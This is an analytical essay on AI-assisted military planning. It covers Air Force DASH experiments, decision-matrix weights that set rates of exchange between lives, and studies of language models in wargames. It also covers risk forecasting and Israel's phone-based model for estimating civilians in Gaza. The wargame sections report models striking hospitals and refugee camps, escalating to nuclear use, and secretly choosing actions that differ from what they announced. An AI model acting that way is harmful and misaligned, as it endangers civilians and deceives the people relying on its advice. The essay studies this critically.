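The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the software was as accurate as the humans, but the general said that some of its plans would not have worked because of subtle errors, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. Both accounts can be true, because people also make planning errors. In one case 70 per cent of the recommendations were valid, and the department says that a single change to the algorithm would have raised this to more than 90 per cent.

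Two of the companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. If 70 per cent of 6,000 solutions were valid, 1,800 would not be, and subtle errors are not obvious at a glance. Checking all 6,000 at one minute each would take an officer 100 hours. Since nobody would do this in practice, the software would have to choose the few solutions that a person sees, so how it ranks them would matter more than how many it generates.

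In DASH 3 that September, the task changed from matching weapons to building whole courses of action. Crews from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom had an hour for problems such as planning an air strike, moving aircraft from a damaged base or protecting a disabled ship. According to the Air Force results in Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, people took around 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans were viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of the best tool's plans met the same standard.

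Much of this large gap comes from the experiment's design. Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the programme, explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) that the organisers had deliberately put the crews under stress and outside their normal training. One participant had two years' experience and did not know electronic warfare. People and software received the same 20 or so pages of background, but the people forgot some of it. The company behind the best tool had reworked every spreadsheet and text beforehand so that its program could read them. The comparison also sets the best tool's 97 per cent against 48 per cent for the human crews in general, and Henley gives no figure for the other tools.

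The result still has some value, because real staffs are also tired, rushed and short of specialists, and a program that stores the range of every missile would help them. One lieutenant who took part called some outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on. But organisers added the weather by hand because the simulation could not include it properly, and Ohlund said that no tool was ready for operational use. Generating courses of action is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for producing an executable plan.

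Work continued in 2026. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) reports faster decisions in a related experiment. *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Executive Gov) describes a later DASH in which a member of the Space Force led a mixed crew and competing companies' tools ran inside one government-owned software layer. These experiments focused more on fitting tools and crews together than on whether the plans were better.

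The test for whether a plan is "viable" is also narrow. Ohlund says the software considered risk, fuel, time, routes and the mix of forces, among other things. "Risk" might include the risk to civilians, but no score for it appears in the published accounts. The plan to strike the school in Minab would presumably have passed a check of range, timing and route.

### A decision matrix for the rocket cell

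Once there are several workable plans, staffs often compare them in a decision matrix. They list the criteria, score each plan on each criterion, multiply the scores by weights and add up the results. Software can do this instantly for hundreds of plans. In the rocket case, the staff scores each plan out of 5, where 5 is best, and the weights in each version add up to 1.

| | Night strike | Raid before dawn | Midday strike |
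|---|---|---|---|
| Mission success | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Civilian safety | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Own-force safety | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Speed | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| **Total with equal weights (0.25 each)** | **4.0** | **3.25** | **2.75** |
| **Total with weights 0.3, 0.5, 0.1, 0.1** | **3.0** | **3.7** | **2.7** |

With equal weights, the night strike has the highest total by a clear margin. If civilian safety has a weight of 0.5 and mission success 0.3, the night strike drops to (0.3 × 5) + (0.5 × 1) + (0.1 × 5) + (0.1 × 5) = 3.0, and the raid comes first with 3.7. The staff used the same information about the building, the cell and the residents for both rows of totals and changed only the weights.

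If *w* is the weight on civilian safety and the other three criteria share the rest equally, the night strike scores 5 − 4*w* and the raid scores 3 + *w*. The scores are equal when *w* is 0.4, so the recommendation changes from the strike to the raid when a commander gives civilian safety more weight than that.

The midday strike can also rank first. With weights of 0.1 for mission success, 0.5 for civilian safety, 0.4 for own-force safety and zero for speed, it scores 3.7, against 3.0 for the night strike and 2.8 for the raid. These weights suit someone who wants to protect both residents and soldiers and cares little about how soon the rockets stop. People living under rocket fire might find those priorities hard to accept. Each of the three courses can therefore rank first if only the weights change and the scores stay the same.

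Weights are moral choices because they set a rate of exchange between lives. Suppose that one point of civilian safety represents three residents' deaths and one point of own-force safety represents one soldier's death. Equal weights then make one soldier's life worth three residents' lives. With the second set, where civilian safety weighs five times as much as own-force safety, a resident's life is worth about 1.7 soldiers' lives. Few commanders would write down either figure, but anyone who accepts the total from one set of weights also accepts the rate it implies. The scale matters as much as the weights, because changing the number of deaths per point would also change the rate.

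Setting equal weights, as a developer may well do by default, doesn't avoid the choice, because the result still depends on how someone divided up the criteria. Mission success and speed, which both reward stopping the cell early, together make up half of the equal-weight total. If the staff averages these two into one criterion and gives the resulting three criteria equal weights, the totals become 3.67 for the night strike, 3.17 for the midday strike and 3.0 for the raid, which falls from second place to last.

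Armies have long known that the choice of weights can decide which plan comes out ahead. Army Chemical Review (2016), a US Army professional journal, compares two plans that tie when their unweighted ranks are added. Doubling the weight of the most important criterion favours plan A, while doubling the weight of the least important favours plan B. The article calls the first weighting correct in the sense that it follows the commander's priorities, but the arithmetic cannot show whether those priorities are right. The example also uses ranks instead of scores, which hides how far apart the options are. A plan that would kill one more resident than its rival gets the same rank as a plan that would kill forty more.

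A sensible safeguard is to settle the weights before anyone sees the totals, so that a staff that already prefers the night strike can't keep adjusting them until that option scores highest. The Marine Corps outline lists the commander's evaluation criteria among the inputs to the wargame, so the criteria exist before the results. It also helps to show the commander the weight on civilian safety at which the recommendation changes, here 0.4, because people find it easier to say whether the weight should be above or below that point than to give an exact figure. Each score is also uncertain because it rests on a forecast, and a single number doesn't show how uncertain that forecast is.

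### The law as a filter

A weighted total lets a strength in one row make up for a weakness in another. The night strike gets the lowest score for civilian safety but still comes first with equal weights because it has three fives. Distinction, precautions and proportionality do not allow this kind of trade, so they work as a filter before the scoring. If the night strike fails any of the three, it is excluded despite its score of 4.0, and no further gain in speed or troop safety can change that.

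Proportionality involves a comparison that the matrix does not make. A civilian safety score, whether it is a 1 or a 4, does not show whether the harm would be excessive or acceptable. Someone has to make that legal judgement separately.

Programmers can build such a filter as a hard constraint, which discards every plan that breaks the rule, or as a penalty, which subtracts points but can be outweighed by a large enough gain elsewhere. If COA-GPT's scoring included a 10-point penalty for bombing a place on the no-strike list, a plan that bombed a listed hospital and destroyed two enemy units would still gain a net 10 points. A hard constraint would discard that plan. But hard constraints only suit rules that a program can check, such as whether coordinates fall on a listed site, so they don't suit the rule against excessive civilian harm.

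The filter also has to compare plans with one another, because the duty to take precautions extends to the choice of weapon and method. Whether the night strike is lawful may depend on what else the commander could do. The strike might pass the proportionality test on its own, but may fail the duty to minimise harm if an officer points out that a much smaller bomb would stop the cell just as surely and leave the apartment block standing. The staff therefore has to repeat the legal check whenever someone adds an option.

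### Options that nobody generated

A matrix can only rank the plans that are in it. The staff in the rocket case might also have jammed the cell's radios, kept a drone overhead until its members drove away from the block, or found a way to get the residents out first. If nobody proposes these options, the commander will choose among two bombs and a raid and may believe there was no gentler way.

Software could make this problem better or worse. Ohlund's argument for DASH 3 is that machines can explore many more routes and combinations than a crew can, and so keep more options open. That is plausible for options the program can express. The test version of COA-GPT could give a unit only two commands: move to a place while fighting any enemy on the way, or attack a particular enemy unit. It could not use these to write a plan to wait, warn or withdraw under fire, however many plans it produced.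 Even thousands of solutions may differ only in which aircraft drops which bomb.

Some experimental evidence suggests that a fixed list of options hides alternatives. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight language models to choose among set responses to nuclear crises and policy questions, then repeated a sample with "None of the above" added. The models chose it in 19 per cent of the answers about escalation and 39 per cent of the others. On arms control, where the original choice was whether to cooperate, 14 of 24 answers rejected both options, and all 14 proposed cooperating on conditions. Most of the alternatives combined or qualified the listed options, so the fixed list had not badly distorted the results. For a commander, though, the condition may be the important part, because "strike only if the drone shows the courtyard is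 empty" is a different plan from "strike".

The people who write a planning system's vocabulary therefore decide part of the outcome before any mission begins. *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process*, which favours using AI in planning, lists the exclusion of moral, human and contextual factors among the risks. A simple remedy is to have a person write down at least one option before looking at the software's list, and to require one course of action that uses no weapons. This would not take long, even in the rocket case.

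### What language models recommend in simulated conflicts

The weights in a decision matrix are visible, but a language model that writes or ranks plans has tendencies from its training that no one can simply look up. Researchers have tried to measure these tendencies by having models play out conflicts. The tendencies now matter in practice. Park and colleagues cite reports that the US military has built Anthropic's Claude into Maven, where it helps analyse intelligence and prioritise possible targets.

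The first well-known results date from 2024 and concern models of GPT-4's generation and earlier. Rivera and colleagues let models govern invented countries in wargames. According to a summary by Jensen and colleagues, most models escalated, often suddenly and without a reliable pattern, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were more aggressive than the experts and made different choices when the scenario changed.

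Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, adapted Rivera's method to study which targets the models choose, a question closer to the rocket case. In each simulation, six invented countries, all run by the same model, fought an air conflict over 14 turns. Every turn, each country picked up to three actions from a list of 30. Half of the actions were strikes, with five on military targets, five on "dual-use" targets used by both civilians and the military, such as bridges and power stations, and five on civilian targets, including a hospital and a refugee camp. Drinkall ran 30 simulations per model, ten in each of three regions.

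| Model | Strikes on civilian targets per simulation | Simulations with at least one | Strikes on dual-use targets per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (Meta) | 3.47 | about two-thirds | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 1.50 | about one-third | 16.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 (Google) | 0.90 | about one-sixth | 14.77 |

Six countries with three actions each per turn can take 252 actions over 14 turns, so even Llama chose an openly civilian target in only about 1.4 per cent of them. Only the gap between Llama and Gemini in the number of civilian strikes was statistically reliable. But even one strike on a hospital is unacceptable, and all three models chose civilian targets in some of their runs. The dual-use strikes were far more common and are harder to judge, since attacking a railway station may be lawful or not depending on who uses it.

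Drinkall also gave each civilian and dual-use target a casualty figure, based on three similar past attacks. A strike on a bridge counted as 5 deaths and one on a hospital as 210. The average per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. All three models showed this rise, so testing a planning assistant with a single question could miss how its advice changes over a long operation. The region made little consistent difference.

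The study has weaknesses, most of which Drinkall points out. Fifteen of the 30 actions offered were strikes, which may itself encourage violence. There was no human comparison group, so nobody knows how often officers playing the same game would have bombed the power station. The labels were also plain, and a staff officer would be unlikely to miss a recommendation to attack something called "Civilian Hospital". The greater danger in practice is a hospital that the database lists as a barracks, which no test of this kind covers.

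Two large tests of newer models in 2026 produced results that seem to contradict each other. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the one announced. The choices ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, but only Gemini chose it deliberately. In the two cases involving GPT-5.2, a random "accident" built into the game escalated an already extreme choice.

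Across all 21 games, no model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position. GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in every game with a time limit. The games with time limits used different scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. Still, staff who tell a planning assistant "the cell may leave by noon" are also giving it a deadline.

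Jensen and colleagues found far more restraint with a different method. They gave 151 expert-written scenarios to eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7. In the scenarios, the models advised real countries. Each model answered every version of every question five times, producing about 380,000 answers in total. In the escalation scenarios, no model recommended using nuclear weapons in more than 2 per cent of its answers, but the models recommended threatening to use them in 8 to 22 per cent, depending on the model.

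GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so the difference in results cannot be due only to the age of the models. Payne counts games, in which a model has many turns to cross a line, while Jensen and colleagues count single answers. Payne's models were also trying to beat an opponent who was escalating too, whereas the models in the other study were advising on one decision. A planning assistant that a staff consults repeatedly during a battle partly resembles both set-ups. Neither study repeats Drinkall's test of targets, so they cannot show whether newer models would pick hospitals less often. Developers have since released newer models, and a military version with its own instructions, documents and tools may behave differently.

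The most directly useful finding for a staff is that a model's answer often changes when the options are reordered. When Jensen and colleagues put the same escalation question to a model five times, changing only the order of the options, all five answers agreed in 43 per cent of cases. The figure ranged from 25 per cent for DeepSeek to 72 per cent for Gemini. In 24 per cent of cases the model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Consistency does not prove good judgement, since Gemini was the most consistent model and also chose nuclear use most often. But if a system recommends the raid in three runs and the night strike in two, the commander ought to know that, and the staff can only find out by asking more than once.

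## Predicting the risk to the mission, to soldiers and to civilians

The forecasts used in the decision matrix, such as how likely the raid is to succeed or how many residents the night strike would kill, usually come from running a simulation many times.

### From assumptions to probabilities

Suppose the staff gives the program these assumptions about the raid. There is a 30 per cent chance that the cell notices the soldiers coming. If it doesn't, the raid succeeds and no soldiers or residents are hurt. If it does, two soldiers die, the raid succeeds six times in ten, and half the time the fighting reaches the apartment block and kills four residents. In each run the program draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is below 0.3, the cell has noticed, and further draws determine the other outcomes. Over 10,000 runs, the raid succeeds about 8,800 times, and an average of about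 0.6 soldiers and 0.6 residents die per run.

An officer could work this out on paper, since 0.7 + (0.3 × 0.6) = 0.88. Simulation becomes useful when an operation has hundreds of steps that affect one another. With 10,000 runs, random variation moves the success rate by less than one percentage point. But somebody guessed the 30 per cent chance of being noticed, perhaps from a handful of earlier raids, and more runs would not improve that guess. If the real chance is 60 per cent, success drops to 76 per cent and the expected losses of both soldiers and residents double.

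Running a simulation too few times can also miss rare outcomes. In ten runs, the number Zhang and Li used for each version of their simulated battles, an outcome with a 2 per cent chance per run has an 82 per cent chance of never appearing. Zhang and Li also instructed the language model to focus its summary on average hit rates and the number of completed missions.

The commander may see only "88 per cent success". A range of "76 to 88 per cent" shows the uncertainty better if its two ends reflect different assumptions about how alert the cell is. But a range could also show how much the results varied from run to run, which is a different kind of uncertainty, and the commander can't tell which is meant unless the range is labelled. A distribution lists the possible results with their probabilities. For the raid, it would show an 85 per cent chance that no resident dies and a 15 per cent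 chance that four do, whereas the average, 0.6 deaths, does not occur in any run.

### One certain death or a small chance of fifty

Plan A is certain to kill one civilian. Plan B has a 2 per cent chance of killing fifty and otherwise kills nobody. The program calculates the expected number of deaths by multiplying each possible death toll by its probability and adding the products, which gives 1 × 1 = 1 for plan A and 0.02 × 50 = 1 for plan B. The plans look equal if the screen shows only this number, but plan B looks better if the screen shows the range for the middle 90 per cent of runs, because nobody dies under plan B in any of those runs. The screen has to show the full distribution for the commander to see that plan B could kill fifty civilians.

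Many people don't regard the two plans as equal, and they disagree about which is worse. Some would choose plan A because fifty deaths in one building can wipe out whole families and leave nobody to look after the survivors, unlike fifty deaths in fifty places. They may also distrust the 2 per cent estimate, because forecasts of rare disasters tend to rest on little evidence. If the true figure is 4 per cent, plan B's expected deaths double. The maximin rule, which compares plans only by their worst outcomes, also favours plan A. It would do so even if the chance of disaster were one in a million, so few people would want to follow it in every case.

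The argument for plan B is that everyone will probably live, whereas plan A is certain to kill somebody. This argument is reasonable for a single strike but much weaker for an air force that adopts plan B as its standard method, because the chance of at least one disaster over 100 strikes is 87 per cent. The expected toll over those strikes is 100 deaths under either plan.

### Checking the forecasts

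A program's forecasts are well calibrated if events happen about as often as its stated probabilities imply. If it gives many raids a 70 per cent chance of success, about 70 per cent of them should succeed. The Brier score measures the accuracy of such forecasts. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so a lower score is better.

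Say a program gave four raids success chances of 90, 80, 70 and 60 per cent, and only the last one failed. The squared errors are 0.01, 0.04, 0.09 and 0.36, and the score is their average, 0.125. Predicting 50 per cent every time would have scored 0.25. Predicting 75 per cent every time would have been perfectly calibrated, since three of the four raids succeeded, but would have scored 0.1875 because it doesn't distinguish promising raids from poor ones.

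The Brier score is much less help with rare disasters. Suppose two programs assess the same fifty strikes. The first gives each strike a 2 per cent chance of killing fifty people, and the second gives it no chance. If one disaster happens, the number the first program's estimates imply, the programs get nearly identical scores of 0.0196 and 0.0200. If none happens, the second program gets the better score. The calculation also treats a missed disaster the same way whether it killed one person or fifty.

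More data would help, but armies seldom have enough of it. If the true risk is 4 per cent and the program estimates 2 per cent, 100 strikes still have a 23 per cent chance of producing two or fewer disasters, which would make the program look right. Some kinds of fighting do yield usable records. Luban (2011), in *Risk Taking and Force Protection*, writes that a modern army probably knows how many casualties its troops have recently suffered in house-to-house fighting, and so may be able to calculate the risk per house searched. In other situations, Luban writes, the estimate may be no more precise than "pretty risky".

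The ICRC warns that unpredictable and deceptive behaviour by an enemy can quickly make a system's training data obsolete. For example, a rocket cell that learns how the last raid came in will post a lookout there. The ICRC also warns that it is hard to ensure that test data represent the conditions in which the system will be used. Armies also do not always record outcomes fully, as the missing assessment of the Minab strike showed.

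### Deaths after the attack

Combat simulations usually end when the fighting ends, but people may keep dying afterwards. A bomb that cuts the power to a pumping station may kill nobody at first, but families start drinking from a dirty river, and small children and the sick may die weeks later. A hospital without mains power can run its ventilators only until its generator runs out of fuel. If surgeons can't operate, wounded people who would normally survive may die, so the same blast kills more people in a district whose hospital has already failed.

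In the rocket case, suppose the hospital's power cable runs under the street. The night strike has a 50 per cent chance of cutting it. If it does, there is a 20 per cent chance that repairs will take longer than the generator's fuel lasts, in which case ten patients will die. This adds 0.5 × 0.2 × 10 = 1 expected death to the four in the apartment block, an increase of a quarter. All three inputs are uncertain, because they depend on repair crews, fuel deliveries and other strikes that week. But leaving the cable out of the model has the same effect as entering zero, and the staff has good reason to think zero is too low.

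Assessing strikes one at a time can also hide the problem. An electricity network may cope with losing one or two substations but fail when it loses a third, yet separate forecasts for the three strikes could each show almost no lasting harm. This matters most for bridges, power stations and other dual-use targets. The same standard has to apply to waiting, since the cell's rockets could also hit a pumping station.

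### Moving risk from one group to another

The raid lowers the risk to the residents mostly by raising the risk to the soldiers. NATO made the opposite choice in Kosovo in 1999. McMahan (2010), in *The Just Distribution of Harm Between Combatants and Noncombatants*, recounts that the deaths of eighteen American soldiers in Somalia had hurt the Clinton administration politically, so NATO's pilots flew above the range of Serbian anti-aircraft fire. NATO lost nobody in combat, but its pilots identified and hit their targets less accurately, and McMahan concludes that they killed more civilians than they would have by taking greater risks. Some of the dead were Kosovo Albanians, whom the campaign was meant to protect.

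Luban measures such trades with a "risk transfer ratio", the extra risk that civilians bear under the more distant form of attack divided by the risk that soldiers avoid. The night strike kills four residents and no soldiers, while the simulated raid kills an average of 0.6 residents and 0.6 soldiers. The strike therefore adds 3.4 expected deaths among residents and removes 0.6 among soldiers, a ratio of about 5.7 to 1.

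Luban gives the example of Frank Richards, a British soldier in the First World War who had to throw grenades into French cellars where Germans might be hiding. Richards shouted a warning first, in case the people inside were civilians. Luban supposes that shouting carries a 50 per cent risk of death or injury if Germans are there, and that silence is certain to kill or injure any civilians. If only one cellar in ten holds Germans, Richards's risk from shouting is 5 per cent, and Luban puts the ratio of the civilians' risk from silence to Richards's risk from shouting at 20 to 1.

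This calculation allows for the chance that the cellar holds no Germans, but not the chance that it holds no civilians. Allowing for both gives 0.9 / 0.05, or 18 to 1, which makes no practical difference. But if nine cellars in ten held Germans, Luban's method would still give about 2.2 to 1 against staying silent, while the consistent method would give 0.1 / 0.45, or roughly 0.2 to 1. A programmer who copied the published version would build in a preference for shouting, however unlikely it was that civilians were there. Luban acknowledges that the odds of finding civilians matter and that the ratio is not enough on its own. It may be fair to ask a soldier to take a 5 per cent risk but too much to ask for a 50 per cent one.

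The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Risk, Military Ethics and Irregular Warfare* (2011) describes the central question of military ethics as whether to place risk on combatants, non-combatants or the mission. It adds that in irregular warfare, where fighting and civilian life are hard to separate, endangering civilians also endangers the mission.

### Should soldiers take risks to spare enemy civilians?

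In 2005 Asa Kasher, a philosopher at Tel Aviv University, and Amos Yadlin, an Israeli general who later headed military intelligence, proposed a controversial order of priority. As Luban summarises it, an army should put the safety of its own state's civilians, and of others under its effective control, above that of its soldiers, but should put its soldiers' safety above that of enemy civilians outside its control. Kasher and Yadlin describe a soldier as a "citizen in uniform", often a conscript, and argue that the state needs a compelling reason to endanger that citizen. According to McMahan, many people in Israel believed that these ideas had shaped the 2008–09 invasion of Gaza, in which more than a thousand Palestinians and ten Israeli soldiers died.

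Avishai Margalit and Michael Walzer, two well-known writers on the ethics of war, argued against this ranking in May 2009. Sloane describes their main example in *Three Problems with the “As-If” Thesis of Proportionality*. Hezbollah fighters seize Manara, a kibbutz in northern Israel, and shelter among civilians. The civilians are Israelis in the first version, friendly foreign volunteers in the second, foreign protesters against Israeli policy in the third and Lebanese villagers in the fourth. Margalit and Walzer hold that Israel should accept no more civilian harm in any version than it would in the first. An army should fight "with the same care as if your citizens were the noncombatants". Soldiers under fire from a rooftop should therefore try to get close enough to see who is inside, instead of calling in artillery that may destroy the building.

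The two sides answered each other in The New York Review of Books that June. Kasher and Yadlin accepted that soldiers must bear some burden to reduce civilian harm, but denied that they must risk their lives. They said Israel had dropped leaflets and made more than 150,000 warning calls. They also argued that the state had effective control of Manara, so police methods were appropriate there and the example proved nothing about Gaza. Margalit and Walzer replied that an army with effective control of a place has no need to attack it. They added that some people always stay behind after warnings because they are old or sick, are caring for someone who is, or have nowhere to go. Soldiers usually have to put themselves in danger to find out whether these people have left.

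Margalit and Walzer claim an equal duty only to people whom an army's own attack puts at risk. That August, they explained that the United States does not owe Afghans the health care or police protection it owes its own citizens.

Kasher and Yadlin (2016), in *Human Life in the War on Terrorism*, reject the charge that they want soldiers to face "zero risk". They think the danger always present in ground combat is justified, but they question the additional risk a soldier takes only to reduce harm to the enemy's civilians. They also object that Walzer's phrase "some risk" is too vague for an army, since two brigade commanders might read it very differently. They add that separating fighters from their neighbours before an attack loses the element of surprise. Walzer (2020), in *Proportionality and Responsibility*, concedes that warning civilians also warns the enemy, but still thinks that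 soldiers must take such measures.

Kasher and Yadlin want soldiers to limit harm to civilians as long as this endangers neither the mission nor the soldiers' own lives. Despite the denial of "zero risk", soldiers would therefore have to accept little or no additional risk to protect enemy civilians outside the state's control.

McMahan agrees with Margalit and Walzer's conclusion but thinks both sides argue badly. Against Kasher and Yadlin, McMahan imagines a mother who sends her son on a dangerous errand and tells him to protect himself even if bystanders get hurt. Her duty to her son gives him no new right to hurt bystanders, and a state's duty to its soldiers likewise gives them no new right to hurt civilians. Against Margalit and Walzer, McMahan argues that soldiers must take risks because it is their job, as it is for police officers and firefighters, not because they have been trained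 to injure others. McMahan also allows soldiers in a just war to share some risk with civilians whom the operation makes safer overall. That could apply to the people living under rocket fire, but hardly to the residents of the block, who gain nothing from the strike.

Luban reaches a similar result by asking where the danger comes from. He argues that soldiers have a special duty to protect their own people from the enemy's violence, but that everyone has a duty to protect the innocent from violence they themselves cause. He also put the question to a few officers who taught ethics at West Point, most of them majors who had fought in Iraq. One was unsure whether a soldier must value his own life less than a civilian's, "but I insist that he must not treat his own life as more valuable". Luban admits that the sample is tiny and unrepresentative.

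Sloane objects that "as if they were your own" is a poor legal standard, because a government that cares little for its own people, such as North Korea's, could treat foreign civilians however it liked. Sloane adds that most people accept some preference for fellow citizens, and that no army has ever met the standard, including NATO in Kosovo. The North Korean example shows that the standard needs a fixed minimum. The appeal to partiality is weaker, because Luban allows soldiers to take heroic risks for their own side's civilians, provided they give everyone else the minimum care they would owe their own.

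Writers have since applied the test to the war in Gaza that began in 2023. In *Why all Civilian Lives Matter Equally, According to a Military Ethicist*, Wolfendale asks whether Israel would have thought an attack on Shifa hospital justified if the command base had been under an Israeli hospital, with Israeli civilians at risk. The National Interest's *Just and Unjust Wars in Palestine* argues that Walzer fails to apply his own principle to Gaza. It also argues that Israel could have fought Hamas inside the tunnels, although more Israeli soldiers would have died.

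Margalit and Walzer have the stronger argument about nationality, since neither effective control nor a state's duty to its soldiers explains why it should owe a foreign bystander less than a citizen. But they cannot say how much risk soldiers should accept to protect civilians, and Kasher and Yadlin are right that an army has to give its soldiers some answer.

### Putting weights on lives

A program that ranks plans by risk needs a weight for each group's deaths. The table uses the expected losses from the simulation, without the hospital cable.

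| How the program counts deaths | Night strike | Raid | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers only | 0 | 0.6 | Strike |
| Soldiers and residents equally | 4 | 1.2 | Raid |
| One soldier as three residents | 4 | 2.4 | Raid |
| One soldier as ten residents | 4 | 6.6 | Strike |

The ranking changes when a soldier counts for about 5.7 residents, which is also Luban's risk transfer ratio. Equal weights match the simplest view Luban considers, that all lives have equal worth. Luban thinks soldiers should sometimes accept more risk than they spare civilians, which would mean counting a soldier as less than one resident. Kasher and Yadlin's ranking requires counting a soldier as more than one of these residents, but they don't say how many more. The first row gives civilian deaths a weight of zero, though it may look neutral because it contains no judgement about civilians.

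The ranking still depends on the factual assumptions. If the cell has a 60 per cent chance of noticing the raid, the ranking changes at about 2.3 residents per soldier instead of 5.7. A program that counts one soldier as three residents would then recommend the strike, even though its weights had not changed.

Developers can avoid fixed weights by showing soldiers' and residents' predicted deaths in separate columns and leaving the comparison to the commander. They could also apply Margalit and Walzer's test by having the program rank the plans again as if the residents were the commander's own citizens. If the raid then moves ahead of the strike, the first ranking depended on the residents' nationality.

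## Estimating how many civilians are present, and checking the result

A forecast of civilian deaths depends on how many people are near the target when the weapon lands. If the forecast of four deaths from the night strike assumes that half the apartment block's residents have fled, but nobody has left, it should be about eight. Engineers can't measure the number of people in a building on a given night through weapons testing, as they can the distance a bomb's fragments fly.

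### Census figures, surveillance and phone signals

The simplest method multiplies population density by the size of the collateral hazard area, the zone around the aimpoint where the risk to civilians exceeds a set level. If a district has 20,000 people per square kilometre and the hazard area is a circle with a radius of 50 metres, the circle covers about 7,850 square metres and the estimate is 157 people. The estimate is the same for a car park and a tower block, and for noon and midnight, unless the staff has separate densities for different kinds of land and times of day.

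Census figures also go out of date, especially in a war. Human Rights Watch (2024) found data that the Israeli military had put online, apparently by mistake, in the source code of its Gaza evacuation website. The population figures matched a census about ten years old. Just Security's *Lies, Damned Lies, and Statistics* points out that more than a quarter of Gaza's people were born after that census. Human Rights Watch's news release on the findings, *Gaza* (2024), links the data both to tracking evacuations and to forecasting civilian harm from attacks, though the organization could not confirm how the military used the data.

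Surveillance of the building itself is usually better. A drone that stays overhead for several days lets analysts count who goes in and out. Surveillance works less well when there is only time for a quick look before a strike, because a camera can't see through a roof and people who took shelter before the drone arrived may not come out. It also takes aircraft and analysts that a busy headquarters may not have.

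Phone signals cost much less to use and cover a whole city at once. They show roughly how many phones are active in an area, and an analyst can compare that number with the prewar number to estimate how many people have left.

### The phone-based model in Gaza

The fullest account of this method comes from a New York Times investigation. Kingsley (2024), in *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians*, drew with several colleagues on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, 17 of whom said that intelligence officers routinely used a simple model when they lacked better data. The military divided Gaza into 620 sectors, most of them the size of a few city blocks. It estimated the number of working phones in each sector from the signals that reached cell towers, and compared phone and Wi-Fi use with pre-war levels. Officers then assumed that the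 residents of any given building had left at the same rate as the rest of the sector:

people in the building = pre-war residents × share of the sector's population still present

If ten people lived in a house before the war and the sector is 80 per cent empty, the model estimates that two remain. +972 Magazine's *Israel is falsely designating Gaza areas as empty*, published in June 2025, reported that the army was still using this calculation. Its two intelligence sources said that tables marked a sector "green" when the model estimated that 20 per cent or less of the population remained, and that the army often bombed houses in those sectors without examining them individually. One source, who had served in a part of Khan Younis marked green, said the area had clearly not emptied.

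Kingsley describes several flaws in the model. It needs people to have electricity and a working network, and Gaza often had neither. A sector can turn green with half its residents still there if only 40 per cent of their phones are charged and connected, because phone activity then falls to 20 per cent of its old level. Tower signals can also place a phone in the wrong neighbourhood.

Just Security adds that nobody outside the military knows how the model treats small children, old people and others who may not carry phones. Because the pre-war phone count missed these people too, their lack of phones distorts the result only if they are less likely to leave than everyone else, which is probable. Muhammad Shehada, a political analyst from Gaza, told +972 Magazine that people who are old, disabled or pregnant, and orphans with nobody to help them, remain even in areas that Israel has long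 occupied.

People in a war also crowd together. Suppose a sector has 100 houses that each held ten people, and 800 of the 1,000 residents have left. The model estimates two people in every house. If the remaining 200 have gathered in ten houses, those houses hold twenty people each and the other ninety are empty. The model's total for the sector is then correct, but its estimate for every house is wrong.

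The choice of target makes this worse. The army often struck when a militant seemed to be spending the night at home. If families tend to leave or stay together, finding him at home suggests that the rest of the household is there too. The sector average would then be much too low for the house the army has decided to bomb, because it includes all the houses whose families fled.

A strike on the edge of Gaza City on 16 November 2023 combined nearly all of these problems. The Israeli military said it was aiming at a tunnel, and it hit a three-storey house where 16 members of the Malaka family had lived before the war. Dozens of relatives had since moved in. Because the surrounding neighbourhood had largely emptied, the model would have produced an estimate of only a handful of people. A network failure several hours earlier meant that even a search for the residents' own phones might have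 found nobody. Two surviving brothers drew up a family tree of the 52 people inside and counted at least 42 dead.

An estimate can also be out of date by the time of the attack. Eight officers told Kingsley's team that hours often passed between the assessment and the strike. In one case that November, nobody had checked on a money changer linked to Palestinian Islamic Jihad for seven hours before the strike. The strike killed two women, and the money changer was no longer there.

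### Israel's response, and what was feasible

From November 2023 onwards, American special operations commanders told their Israeli counterparts that the model's estimates were badly wrong. Israeli air force analysts urged colleagues to use more drones to look for civilians, but internal assessments show that little or nothing changed for at least several weeks.

In a 700-word statement to The New York Times, the Israeli military did not address questions about the model. It said its methods, including its use of digital technology, follow the law, and that the scale of the Hamas attack, the group's tunnels and its practice of hiding among civilians affected which precautions were feasible. Human Rights Watch sent the military detailed questions in May 2024 and had received no answer by September. +972 Magazine's report includes no response either.

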